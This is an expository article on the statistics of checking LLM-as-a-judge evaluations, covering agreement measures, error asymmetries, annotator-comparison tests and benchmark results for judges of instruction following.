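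J can be the same for judges that make very different mistakes. A judge with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50% has a J of 0.5, and so does one with 75% on both. When one answer is rare, J also depends heavily on the few items with that answer, so it can be very uncertain even when the total number of items is large.

### Finding the rare failures

Imbalanced labels are a particular problem when a judge checks constraints one at a time. In IF-RewardBench, the responses follow 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "followed" would be 74.6% accurate.

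Suppose a judge checks 200 constraints in roughly that proportion, 149 followed and 51 broken, and correctly labels 145 of the followed ones and 31 of the broken ones. It is right 176 times, or 88%, the same as the judge of pairs, but it misses 20 of the 51 violations.

For the violations alone, researchers often report precision, the share of the judge's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of violations it finds. F1 combines them:

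F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This judge raised 35 alarms, 31 of them correct, so its precision is 89%. Its recall is 61% and its F1 is 0.72.

| | Judge of 200 pairs | Judge of 200 constraints | Always "followed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (A, or followed) | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Specificity (B, or broken) | 84% | 61% | 0% |
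| Youden's J | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0 |
| F1 on violations | – | 0.72 | 0 |

A report has to state which class F1 refers to. F1 for the followed constraints would be 0.92 for this judge and 0.85 for the one that always answers "followed". A judge that misses many violations can also have the same F1 as one that raises many false alarms, so the score doesn't show which error is more common.

Tang and Qu's study, published in November 2026, shows how a judge can look accurate while missing most of what it was supposed to find. They used BLiMP, a grammar test made up of pairs of English sentences, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. On 19 pairs, no more than half of them chose the intended sentence, which suggests that the benchmark's label may be wrong. A judge that always chose the intended sentence would agree with most of the people on about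 94.5% of the pairs, but it would flag none of the 19 doubtful labels.

Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, chose the better sentence in each pair. They agreed with the majority of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, about as often as a validator that accepted every label. A panel of five people reached 93.4%. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the doubtful pairs, while a single person found 47%.

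Nineteen doubtful pairs are too few for precise estimates. The gap was smaller on a larger set in Quebec French, which had 112 doubtful pairs among 1,693. The models found 38% to 46% of them, and one person found 50%. When the models instead rated each English sentence separately, they found 38% to 52% of the doubtful pairs but raised many more false alarms, so their F1 at best matched one person's.

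Models that check other models' work often have high sensitivity but low specificity. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 language models checking feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most of the models almost always accepted the feedback, whether or not it was correct.

### Measuring a ranking

When a judge ranks several responses to one prompt, researchers can use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. They take every pair of responses in the ranking and calculate

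τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Four responses make six pairs. If the judge swaps two adjacent responses in the ranking, it gets five pairs right and one wrong, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a reversed one scores −1. If experts could not rank some pairs, as with the sentences about the cat and the bees, the calculation should exclude those pairs or use a version of τ that allows for ties.

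The score is 0.67 whether the judge swaps the best two responses or the worst two. But in best-of-n selection, the software keeps only the top response, so only swapping the best two does harm, because the software then keeps the second-best response.

Rank correlation also ignores how far apart the responses are. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one person on 20 pairs, each containing a piece of computer code before and after a language model tidied it up. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 (Spearman's, a similar measure), and both nearly always preferred the tidied version. But the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the person's. With one human rater and so few pairs, we can't tell which was closer to the truth.

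Comparing rankings of whole models is also imprecise, because there are usually few models to rank. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges' rankings of 20 chatbots with the rankings from human votes. For one of their best judges, built on Google's Gemma 4 31B, the Spearman correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.91. With so few chatbots, a noticeable difference between judges could go undetected.

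### Comparing the judge with people on equal terms

The same judge had a kappa of only 0.17 with the individual votes, which came from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The researchers did little better when they relabelled 200 instructions themselves, with a kappa of 0.2. People's preferences between strong chatbots vary so much that nobody could reach a high kappa against individual votes.

Researchers have to measure human agreement in the same way as the judge's. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) had five people and GPT-5 check whether a model had correctly predicted a person's reason for wanting help. On 48 samples, GPT-5's kappa with the people's majority vote was 0.909, while the average kappa between two people was 0.855. A majority vote is easier to agree with than one person because it cancels many individual mistakes, so the higher kappa doesn't show that GPT-5 was a better judge than the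 people.

To see how large this advantage can be, suppose five people each choose correctly on 90% of pairs, with unrelated errors. Any two of them agree on 82% of pairs. Their majority vote is right on 99% of pairs, so a judge that is also right on 90% matches the vote on 89%. The judge therefore appears seven points better than each person, although it is equally accurate.

The fair method is to leave out each person in turn and score both that person and the judge against the others, as He and colleagues did with their software data. Tang and Qu likewise scored people and models against the same held-out raters. He and colleagues also used a simpler method, in which they treated the judge as one more rater, calculated its agreement with each person separately, and compared the average with the average agreement between two people.

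An unequal comparison can also make the judge look worse relative to humans. Thakur and colleagues scored three people against a majority that included their own votes, which gave a Scott's pi of 0.96. They then scored the judges against a single person and reported that the best judge was 8 points behind the humans. Part of that gap may exist because the humans had an easier target.

*The Alien Space of Science* makes a more equal comparison on research reports, 68% for the judge against 58% for the experts, because both figures compare one verdict with one verdict. If all five experts chose a winner on each of the ten pairs, 68% means 34 matches out of 50. If the judge's verdict had been different on one pair where all five experts agreed, its figure would have moved by ten points, which is the entire gap.

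The result is consistent with the judge being as useful as one more expert, and there is no sign that it was worse. It doesn't establish that the judge is better than an expert, or that its verdicts are usually correct. Experts who agree 58% of the time are barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so their agreement rate is easy to exceed.

*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, used 869 human labels to check its judge. The judge agreed with people on 82.6% of pass/fail verdicts, and people agreed with each other on 79.3%. However, before giving their own verdicts, the annotators saw the evidence the judge had cited, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

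### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even in a fair comparison, the difference between the judge and the people could be due to chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the hold-out method into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result.

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same items.
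2. The researcher holds out one person. On each item, the judge's score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge. The held-out person gets a score in the same way.
3. The judge earns a point on an item if its score is at least as high as the person's, and the person earns a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. When the scores are equal, both earn a point.
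4. The researcher averages the points over all items. A t-test then checks whether the judge's average is higher than the person's average minus an allowance, written ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three people vote A, A and B on a pair and the judge picks A. If we hold out the person who voted B, the other two both agree with the judge and not with that person, so only the judge earns a point. If we hold out one of the people who voted A, the remaining votes are A and B. The judge and the held-out person each match one of those two votes, so both earn a point.

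Now take 100 pairs and one held-out expert. The judge does better on 10 pairs, the expert does better on 15, and they are level on 75. The judge's average is 0.85 and the expert's is 0.90. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so

t = (0.05 − ε) / 0.05.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that a cheaper judge can be worth using even if it is slightly worse. With ε = 0.2, t is −3 and the judge beats this expert. With ε = 0.1, t is −1, which is not significant, and the judge loses. The same judge can therefore pass or fail on the same verdicts, depending on ε, and the allowance is largest for experts, whose judgment is the hardest to replace. A pass with ε = 0.2 means only that the judge is probably not much worse than an expert.

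None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed on pairs from MT-Bench, though all were from 2024 or earlier and current models might do better. GPT-4o failed even though it did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items. Each pair had about two expert labels, so holding out one expert usually left only one to compare with, and a single opinion is a noisy standard.

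A judge can also pass because the human annotators were careless, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to describe their annotators and report how well they agreed with each other.

### When different people label different items

The Alternative Annotator Test was designed for data in which the same people label every item. Large projects often divide the work among many people who each label a few items, and this made the test unsuitable for 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected. Their AltRA-Test doesn't require a record of who gave which label.

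The software draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It makes a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three, then measures agreement in both versions with Krippendorff's alpha. The difference shows what happens to the panel's agreement when the judge takes one person's place. The researchers allow disagreement to grow by a tenth:

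margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement in the panel that includes the judge has to stay above 0.56. The software repeats the procedure many times, 300 in the main experiments. The judge passes if agreement stays within the margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues checked the test against known answers on CIFAR-10H, a set of labelled photographs. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Results across the datasets depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset called Loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and replacing one label with a judge's lowered it to 0.61 or less.

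About 100 items were often enough for a judge to pass, but the simulations showed that tasks with only two possible answers, such as pairwise comparison without ties, need more. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random also began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of human preferences between generated outputs were below that threshold.

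The AltRA-Test still needs at least three labels on every item. IF-RewardBench had two independent labels per response, and many projects have only one. A team with too few labels can collect extra ones for a random sample of items, and bringing 100 items from one label to three takes 200 more labels.

Thakur and colleagues had three people label 1,200 randomly chosen trivia answers. Their labels matched the majority vote 98.5% of the time on average, so the researchers had one person label the rest. When experts agree as rarely as they did on the research reports, one label per item would mostly reflect one person's opinion.

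## What 88% accuracy means and why it can be too low

The judge in the worked examples above matched the experts on 88% of pairs. Two published tests of instruction following report the same figure for real judges, though those judges graded single responses rather than pairs.

### Two judges that scored 88%

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models follow instructions with one to five constraints, added one at a time. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" became a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, saw every version of the instruction and the response to the final version. It marked each constraint as met or not met.

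To check the judge, the researchers drew 100 responses at random, covering all five levels of difficulty and four models. Three experts decided whether each response met all of its constraints, and their majority verdict became the label. The judge agreed with 88% of these labels, while the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time.

The result depended heavily on the prompt. Agreement fell to 79% when the judge didn't see the earlier versions of the instruction. It was only 67% with a prompt that asked for a general quality score from 0 to 10, where any score above 5 counted as meeting every constraint, even though a good response can still break one.

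These figures are rough because they come from only 100 responses. The 95% confidence interval for the 88% accuracy is about 80% to 93%. At 79%, the judge gets nine fewer responses right overall. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop if the shorter prompt caused nine new errors and corrected none, but it could if the prompt caused 20 new errors and corrected 11.

The comparison with the experts also makes the judge look better than it is, again because the judge was scored against a majority vote. If the 85% is the average agreement between two experts and their errors are unrelated, a fourth expert of the same quality would match the majority of the other three about 90% of the time. Under those assumptions, the judge's 88% makes it about as good as one expert, or slightly worse.

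The second figure comes from *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, require models to go against habits they learn in training. One requires a set number of typos in each sentence, and another requires ten pieces of advice without a list. To test the judge, the researchers collected two responses to each question, with scores that human experts had verified. Their first judge gave the right score 88% of the time.

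The researchers then raised the accuracy to 98% by picking the best judge model and prompt template for each of the eight types of instruction and by adding fuller scoring rules and worked examples. But the paper doesn't give the number of responses in this check or mention a separate test set. If the researchers used the same responses to choose the models and templates and to measure the final accuracy, some of the improvement is luck.

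### Evenly spread errors shrink real differences

A judge can pick model A because experts prefer A and the judge is right, or because experts prefer B and the judge is wrong. Adding these cases together gives the win rate that the judge will report on average:

observed win rate = sensitivity × true win rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true win rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for pass rates. Suppose the judge is right on 88% of the pairs that A should win and on 88% of those that B should win. The formula then becomes

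observed win rate = 0.12 + 0.76 × true win rate.

Two equal models still get a measured win rate of 50%. A model with a true win rate of 55% gets 53.8%, one with 70% gets 65.2%, and one that should win every pair gets only 88%. Every lead over 50% shrinks to 0.76 of its true size, and this factor is the judge's Youden's J.

A smaller lead takes more pairs to detect. With a perfect judge, a researcher needs about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that a model with a true win rate of 55% is better than its rival. With a judge that is 88% accurate, the researcher needs about 1,360 pairs, which is more by a factor of 1 / 0.76², or about 1.7. Evenly spread errors therefore do limited harm in a pairwise comparison, because the better model still comes out ahead if the sample is large enough, and extra pairs cost little when a model does the judging.

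Small gaps are common at the top of a ranking. On the English questions in *Inverse IFEval*, the three best models of 2025 scored 75.7, 74.7 and 73.7. A judge with 88% accuracy and evenly spread errors would shrink each of these one-point gaps to about three quarters of a point. Even a judge with 98% accuracy could move a model's score by up to two points, enough to change the order, if its errors all raised or all lowered the score.

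Errors also change the measured pass rate, even when they are equally likely on good and bad responses. If 20% of a model's responses truly pass, the judge in this example will report about 27%, because there are many more bad responses to pass by mistake than good ones to fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which on average overstates any true pass rate below 75% and understates any true pass rate above that.

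Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured this effect on questions about perovskite solar cells. They computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records, so they knew the true accuracy of the six systems that answered the questions. One judge, the open model Qwen3-14B, had the right answer in front of it and gave the correct verdict on 88.4% of 4,530 answers. It wrongly rejected 16.6% of the right answers and accepted 10.3% of the wrong ones, so it seems strict. But it reported an accuracy of 25.2% when the true figure was 20.4%. The formula gives the same result:

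0.834 × 0.204 + 0.103 × 0.796 = 0.252.

About four fifths of the answers were wrong, so the judge added more passes by accepting a tenth of those than it removed by rejecting correct answers. It still ranked the six systems in roughly the right order.

### One-sided errors create differences that aren't there

Now take a judge that is right on 98% of the pairs that A should win but on only 78% of those that B should win. If experts prefer each model equally often, its accuracy is again 88%, and its J is again 0.76. But the formula is now

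observed win rate = 0.22 + 0.76 × true win rate.

If models A and B are equally good, the judge picks A in 60% of pairs and B in 40%. If A is slightly worse, with a true win rate of 45%, the judge still picks A in 56% of pairs. The judge picks each model equally often only when A actually loses about 63% of pairs.

Collecting more pairs makes the wrong answer look more certain. The 95% interval around the 60% runs from 57% to 63% with 1,000 pairs, and from 59% to 61% with 10,000. These intervals account for chance in which pairs the researcher drew, but they are calculated as if the judge's verdicts were all correct.

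Accuracy and J don't show whether a judge's errors fall mostly on one model, so a report should give sensitivity and specificity separately. On a labelled set with 100 pairs for each model, the even judge would make about 12 errors in each direction. The one-sided judge would make about 2 errors against A and 22 against B, which would be easy to see in a table of verdicts.

Current judges do differ in this way. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark answers to 600 very hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Varying the prompt and the amount of reasoning gave them 60 judges, all with an accuracy between 92.7% and 98.3%. But on the 124 answers that nearly all the judges agreed on, the few errors by Gemini 3.7 Flash were all wrong answers it accepted, and the few by GPT-5.5 were all right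 answers it rejected.

The prompt also changed which kind of error the judges made. With a short prompt, 81% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. With a long, detailed prompt, 52% did, although overall accuracy barely changed. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt between two evaluations could therefore see a model's score fall even though the model hasn't changed.

Errors can be far more lopsided than in the 98% and 78% example. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, used several models to find responses that violated its standards. With one prompt, the judge Fanar missed about fourteen violations for every response it wrongly flagged. ChatGPT had more false alarms than missed violations.

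A judge's error rates may also depend on which system wrote the response. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged the solar-cell answers without a reference answer, Han and colleagues found that it accepted 11.1% of wrong answers overall. The rate was between 6% and 11% for systems that searched the text of scientific papers, but 46.6% for a system that also queried a database. Its verdicts put that system's accuracy at 66.4%, when it was 52.6%. A researcher who knew only the overall rate would not have expected so large an error.

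The same can happen in pairwise comparisons. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated the sensitivity and specificity of judges on several pairs of models and found large differences between them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the uncorrected win rate for Claude 4 Opus was consistently too high.

A judge's errors in opposite directions can cancel, making the total accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Given passages from the scientific papers, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 20.8% of the solar-cell answers correct, close to the true 20.4%, but it rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. That total would be good enough for reporting average accuracy, but the individual verdicts would be a poor guide to which answers to trust.

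### Easy pairs hide poor results on hard ones

An accuracy of 88% can be an average of two very different figures. If 70% of the pairs are easy and the judge gets 97% of them right, and the other 30% are hard and it gets 67% right, then

0.70 × 97% + 0.30 × 67% = 88%.

On the hard pairs, this judge is only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. Those pairs often matter most, because a developer who compares a new version of a model with the previous one will mostly see responses of similar quality. If 70% of the developer's pairs are hard, the same judge's accuracy falls to 76%.

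In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. But 47 of the 600 answers were ambiguous, meaning fewer than 90% of the judges gave the same verdict, and average accuracy on those was only about 62%. The average judge therefore made about 18 errors on the 47 ambiguous answers and about 3 on the other 553.

The measured accuracy on the easier answers is probably too high. When at least 90% of the judges agreed on a verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used that verdict as the correct label, so a mistake they shared counted as correct. Only the 47 ambiguous answers were labeled by hand, so the 62% accuracy on those is the better guide to how the judges compare with a person, despite the small sample.

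Accuracy can also vary with the subject. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used a judge to find violations, such as breaches of confidentiality, by AI agents that remember earlier tasks. Its error counts give the following accuracies:

| Dataset | Responses | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 186 | 98.9% |
| Medical | 417 | 87.5% |
| Registrar | 252 | 76.2% |
| All three | 855 | 86.7% |

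Nearly all of the errors were false alarms, which the paper attributes to the judge flagging normal professional practice in the medical and registrar data. The average of 86.7% is fairly close to the figure for the medical data but far from the figures for the other two datasets.

The type of question can matter just as much. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.557 across all the solar-cell answers. On questions about comparing two materials or about a trend over several years, its kappa was 0.09 or less, hardly better than chance. When Han and colleagues gave it the right answers, its kappa on these questions rose to about 0.9.

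To find such weak spots, researchers can divide the labelled set by difficulty or type before they run the judge. Each part needs enough pairs to give a useful estimate. If a set of 200 pairs contains 60 hard ones and the judge gets 40 of those right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on hard pairs runs from 54% to 77%. This interval is narrow enough to show that the judge has a problem with hard pairs, but too wide to show how serious the problem is.

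### When several verdicts must all be right

Suppose a response has five constraints, and a judge checks each one with an accuracy of 88%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five verdicts are right is

0.88⁵ = 53%.

If a judge is right about each constraint 88% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten constraints in a response right 28% of the time. Errors are rarely independent, since a judge that misreads a response may get several constraints wrong at once. This clustering means more responses are judged without any errors. If the errors always came together, the judge would get all ten constraints right 88% of the time.

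Many evaluations of instruction following combine such verdicts into a single pass or fail. Jiang and colleagues report a "hard satisfaction rate", the share of responses that meet every constraint, and a "soft" one, the share of all constraints that the responses meet. If a model meets every constraint but the judge wrongly fails 12% of them at random, the model's soft rate will be 88%, but with five constraints per instruction its hard rate will be only 53%.

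A response that breaks exactly one of its five constraints is much easier for this judge. The judge passes it only by overlooking the broken constraint and accepting the other four, which has a probability of 0.12 × 0.88⁴, or about 7%. It correctly fails the response the other 93% of the time, though sometimes for the wrong reason. Under an all-or-nothing score, the judge's errors therefore mostly penalise good responses, and they do so more as the number of constraints grows.

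GPT-4's hard satisfaction rate in *FollowBench* fell from 84.7% with one constraint to 61.9% with five, but some of that decline could in principle come from the judge making more errors on long instructions, rather than from GPT-4 following them less well. The 88% agreement with experts is reassuring because Jiang and colleagues measured it on the combined verdict for the whole response, so it already includes errors on the separate constraints. But the 100 responses covered five levels of difficulty, and with only about 20 at each level, a judge that was much worse on long instructions could have gone unnoticed.

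### When failures are rare

Developers also use judges to look for failures in a product that works well most of the time. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are failures, and the judge is right on 88% of the failures and 88% of the good responses:

| | Real failures | Good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 88 | 1,188 |
| Judge passes | 12 | 8,712 |

Only 88 of the judge's 1,276 flags, or 7%, are real failures. A person who reviews the flags will read about 14 good responses for every failure. If the developer counts every flag as a failure, the estimated failure rate will be 12.8%, when the true rate is 1%.

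The share of a judge's flags that are correct depends on how common failures are. In the confidentiality checks from *Remembering More, Risking More*, 62 of 855 responses (about 7%) contained a real violation. The judge found 61 of them but also raised 95 false alarms, so only 39% of its flags were correct. Its accuracy was 88.8%. A judge that never flagged anything would have had a higher accuracy, 92.7%, but would have found no violations. The judge that was tested is clearly better despite its lower accuracy, because it narrows 855 responses down to 156 and misses only one violation.

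A judge may also be worse at spotting failures than its overall accuracy suggests. Thakur and colleagues found that right answers were generally easier to judge, and that the ability to recognise wrong answers fell quickly as judge quality declined.

### False alarms in a classroom product

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the effect of rare failures on the judges at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use. Each of its 21 judges looks for one problem, such as a factual error, discriminatory content or excessive praise. Analysts read the flagged responses and decide whether the product needs a fix.

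Most of the flags came to be false alarms. Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and recorded 140,000 failures. The team had a second model recheck those failures, and it did not confirm the problem in 94% of them. Some of these may still have been real failures, since the second model could also be wrong. When the supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate to confirm that the responses had not become worse.

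Rohlfs and colleagues ran the original judges on 2,482 synthetic cases and checked the 4,002 flags the judges raised. Only 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%.

These judges were probably right more than 88% of the time. Twenty-one judges each reviewed 2,482 cases, giving about 52,000 verdicts, of which 3,978 were false alarms. Unless the judges also missed many failures, about 92% of their verdicts were right. The errors accumulated across judges, so although each judge flagged only 7.7% of the cases on average, 84% of the cases received a flag from at least one judge.

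The team made three changes. It ran most of the judges several times (up to five) on each response and flagged the response only if every run failed it. It chose the model separately for each judge. It also rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear and serious problems would count. For example, the judge of excessive praise had failed any response with three phrases of praise close together, even when the praise was specific and came with corrections. Under the new instructions, the number of phrases alone was not enough to fail a response.

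After the revision, the judges raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 were correct, a precision of 48.9%. A judge can avoid false alarms by flagging almost nothing, so the team also wrote 570 responses with obvious, severe failures. The revised judges caught all of them, while some of the original judges had missed a few.

The improvement is large, but the exact figures are uncertain. The team used the same 2,482 cases to choose the new settings and to measure the result, so new cases might produce more false alarms. The team also checked the original flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. The severe examples don't show how many moderate failures the stricter judges now miss.

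The changes did not work for five other judges, which checked whether responses followed instructions. Even the best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the cases, while the median for the 21 successful judges was 0.04%. A judge of excessive praise looks for the same problem every time, but an instruction-following judge has to read all the instructions in a long conversation and check each one, so it has many chances to make a mistake in each verdict. Rohlfs and colleagues concluded that deciding which instructions matter most and building a separate judge for each would be more productive.

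### When 88% is enough

An accuracy of 88% can be enough, because on many tasks people do no better. If two experts agree on 85% to 90% of items, a judge that matches an expert on 88% of them is about as good as a second expert. Replacing it with a person would cost much more and make little difference to accuracy. Some of the judge's apparent errors will also be mistakes in the labels.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) makes this comparison using kappa. On 1,994 items, each with three human labels, the average kappa between two people was 0.801. The study classed a judge as human-like if its kappa was close to that, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b qualified with 0.756. With two possible answers, each right half the time, a kappa of 0.801 corresponds to 90% agreement, and 88% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.76. A judge with 88% accuracy on such data would therefore be roughly in the human-like range.

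A judge as accurate as a person can still be unsuitable for a task, because people may not be accurate enough either. A person who is right 88% of the time on each constraint would get all five right only 53% of the time, and would raise so many false alarms that rare failures would be hard to find among them. People do have an advantage, because several of them can discuss a hard case or vote on it, and their errors may differ more than those from repeated runs of one model.

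An accuracy of 88% can also be enough when the difference between two models is large. If the judge is wrong on 12% of pairs, its errors can move the win rate by at most 12 percentage points, and only if they all favour the same model. If model A has a reported win rate of 65%, its true rate is therefore at least 53%, so A is better whichever model the errors favour. A reported win rate of 55% could come from a true rate as low as 43%, so it doesn't establish which model is better.

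### Setting the required accuracy from the decision

It makes sense to start from the decision and work out how accurate the judge has to be. When the purpose is to find the better of two models, a cautious rule is that

judge's error rate < reported win rate − 50%.

By this rule, a team needs a judge with accuracy above 97% to act on a win rate of 53%. A less accurate judge is acceptable if the labelled set shows that its errors are spread evenly, because the bias is then much smaller than the worst case.

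Both sides of the rule have margins of error. If a judge's measured accuracy is 88% on 200 pairs, its true accuracy could be 83%, so a careful team would require a reported win rate above 67%, plus an allowance for the win rate's own sampling error. The labelled pairs also have to come from the two models being compared. If they come from an easier mix, the error rate on the left side of the rule will be too low.

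When several verdicts must all be right, the team can choose the overall reliability first and then work out the accuracy needed on each constraint. If the judge's errors are independent, it needs an accuracy of 97.5% on each constraint to get all five verdicts right on 88% of responses, and 99% to get them all right on 95% of responses.

When the judge looks for rare failures, how often it flags a good response usually matters most. Suppose 1% of responses are failures, the judge catches 88% of them, and the reviewers want at least half of the flags to be real. The judge can then flag no more than 0.9% of the good responses, which requires a specificity of at least 99.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.9%, the team needs about 340 labelled good responses, even if the judge flags none of them.

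For single verdicts, the choice between a person and the judge depends on how much damage a mistake would do. Suppose a person charges $5 to check a response and is right 95% of the time, while the judge costs almost nothing and is right 88% of the time. Having a person check 100 responses costs $500 and prevents about seven errors, or roughly $71 per error prevented. The judge is the better choice if a wrong verdict does less than $71 of damage, as it probably would when sorting training examples, but the human check is worth paying for if a wrong verdict could lead to a bad medical decision.

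## How accurate judges are at evaluating instruction following

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 97.5% on one test of how well judges evaluate instruction following and 56% on another. Guessing would have given 50% on both. A judge's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing something about the test.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

On LLMBar, the set of 419 pairs, GPT-4 with a plain prompt was about 20 percentage points less accurate on the misleading pairs than on the ordinary ones. Zeng and colleagues found that two weaker judges, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, did no better than guessing on the misleading pairs. The test was unfair to ChatGPT, because the researchers had used it to select those pairs. Two reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict, were right on about 70% of the ordinary pairs but on only 31% and 38% of the misleading ones. If used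 in training, they would reward the wrong response more often than the right one on pairs like these.

Adding a short list of rules to the prompt, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Accuracy reached 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and its own answer before comparing the two responses, still well below the 95% agreement between experts on these pairs. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning first, with the same rules, lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. In its explanations, GPT-4 often favoured the more polished response.

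*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a larger study the next year, suggested that the choice of model matters far more than the prompt. It combined 25 open models with 15 ways of using them as judges, for 375 judges in all, and tested them on both parts of LLMBar, 200 pairs from MT-Bench and 411 pairs of summaries written to a specific request. Averaged over the methods, the models' accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemma 2B to 84.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over the models, the best method reached 67.9%, against 66.2% for a simple prompt. Methods in which copies of a model debated each other scored only about 62%.

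The models ranked in almost the same order whichever method the researchers used, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simple prompt and the average of all 15 methods. Changing the test made more difference. One method that assessed several aspects of quality separately had the highest average accuracy on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, at 77.1%, but scored 42.3% on the misleading ones. With the simple prompt, a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored 82.5% on the ordinary pairs and 36.4% on the misleading ones.

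JUDGE-BENCH, another 2024 study, compared models' judgments with human judgments on 20 datasets covering many kinds of language tasks. The models did relatively well at judging instruction following, but their performance on other tasks was uneven.

### Tests that no longer separate the best judges

Wen and colleagues consider LLMBar and RewardBench 2, a 2025 test of judges and reward models, close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so highly that a test can't distinguish between them. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, two models from late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the open model DeepSeek V3.2, scored 88.7% and 88.1%, a difference of two pairs out of 319. Liu and colleagues had already measured 88.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, so the top score had barely risen in over a year.

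Judges have more room to improve on RewardBench 2. In its instruction-following part, the judge has to find the one response out of four that meets the requirements. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 79.4% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 68.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. If researchers instead counted the pairs in which the judge ranked the right response above a wrong one, Gemini 3 Flash would score between 79% and 93%, depending on how many of the three wrong responses it preferred when it failed.

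### What IF-RewardBench found

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges on their own benchmark, IF-RewardBench, in two ways. In the first, the judge received a checklist of the constraints in an instruction and marked each one as followed or violated. Each response's score was the share of constraints marked as followed, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the experts' ranking. In the second, the judge compared whole responses two at a time without a checklist, and software turned the results into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from games.

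These are the results for people and for seven of the judges, all released in 2025 or earlier. Rank correlation is Kendall's τ, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

| Judge | Rank correlation, with checklist | Rank correlation, whole responses | F1, followed constraints | F1, violated constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – | 0.909 | 0.681 |
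| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.901 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | – | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.897 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | 0.845 | 0.335 |

If there are no ties, Gemini 3 Pro's rank correlation of 0.609 means that it put about 80% of pairs in the right order, and people's rank correlation of 0.755 means that they got about 88% right.

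The human figure is the accuracy of a group. Wen and colleagues had new annotators and inspectors follow the same procedure that produced the labels, and together they were probably more accurate than any one of them would have been alone. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than this small team of careful people, but the results don't show how it compares with a single annotator.

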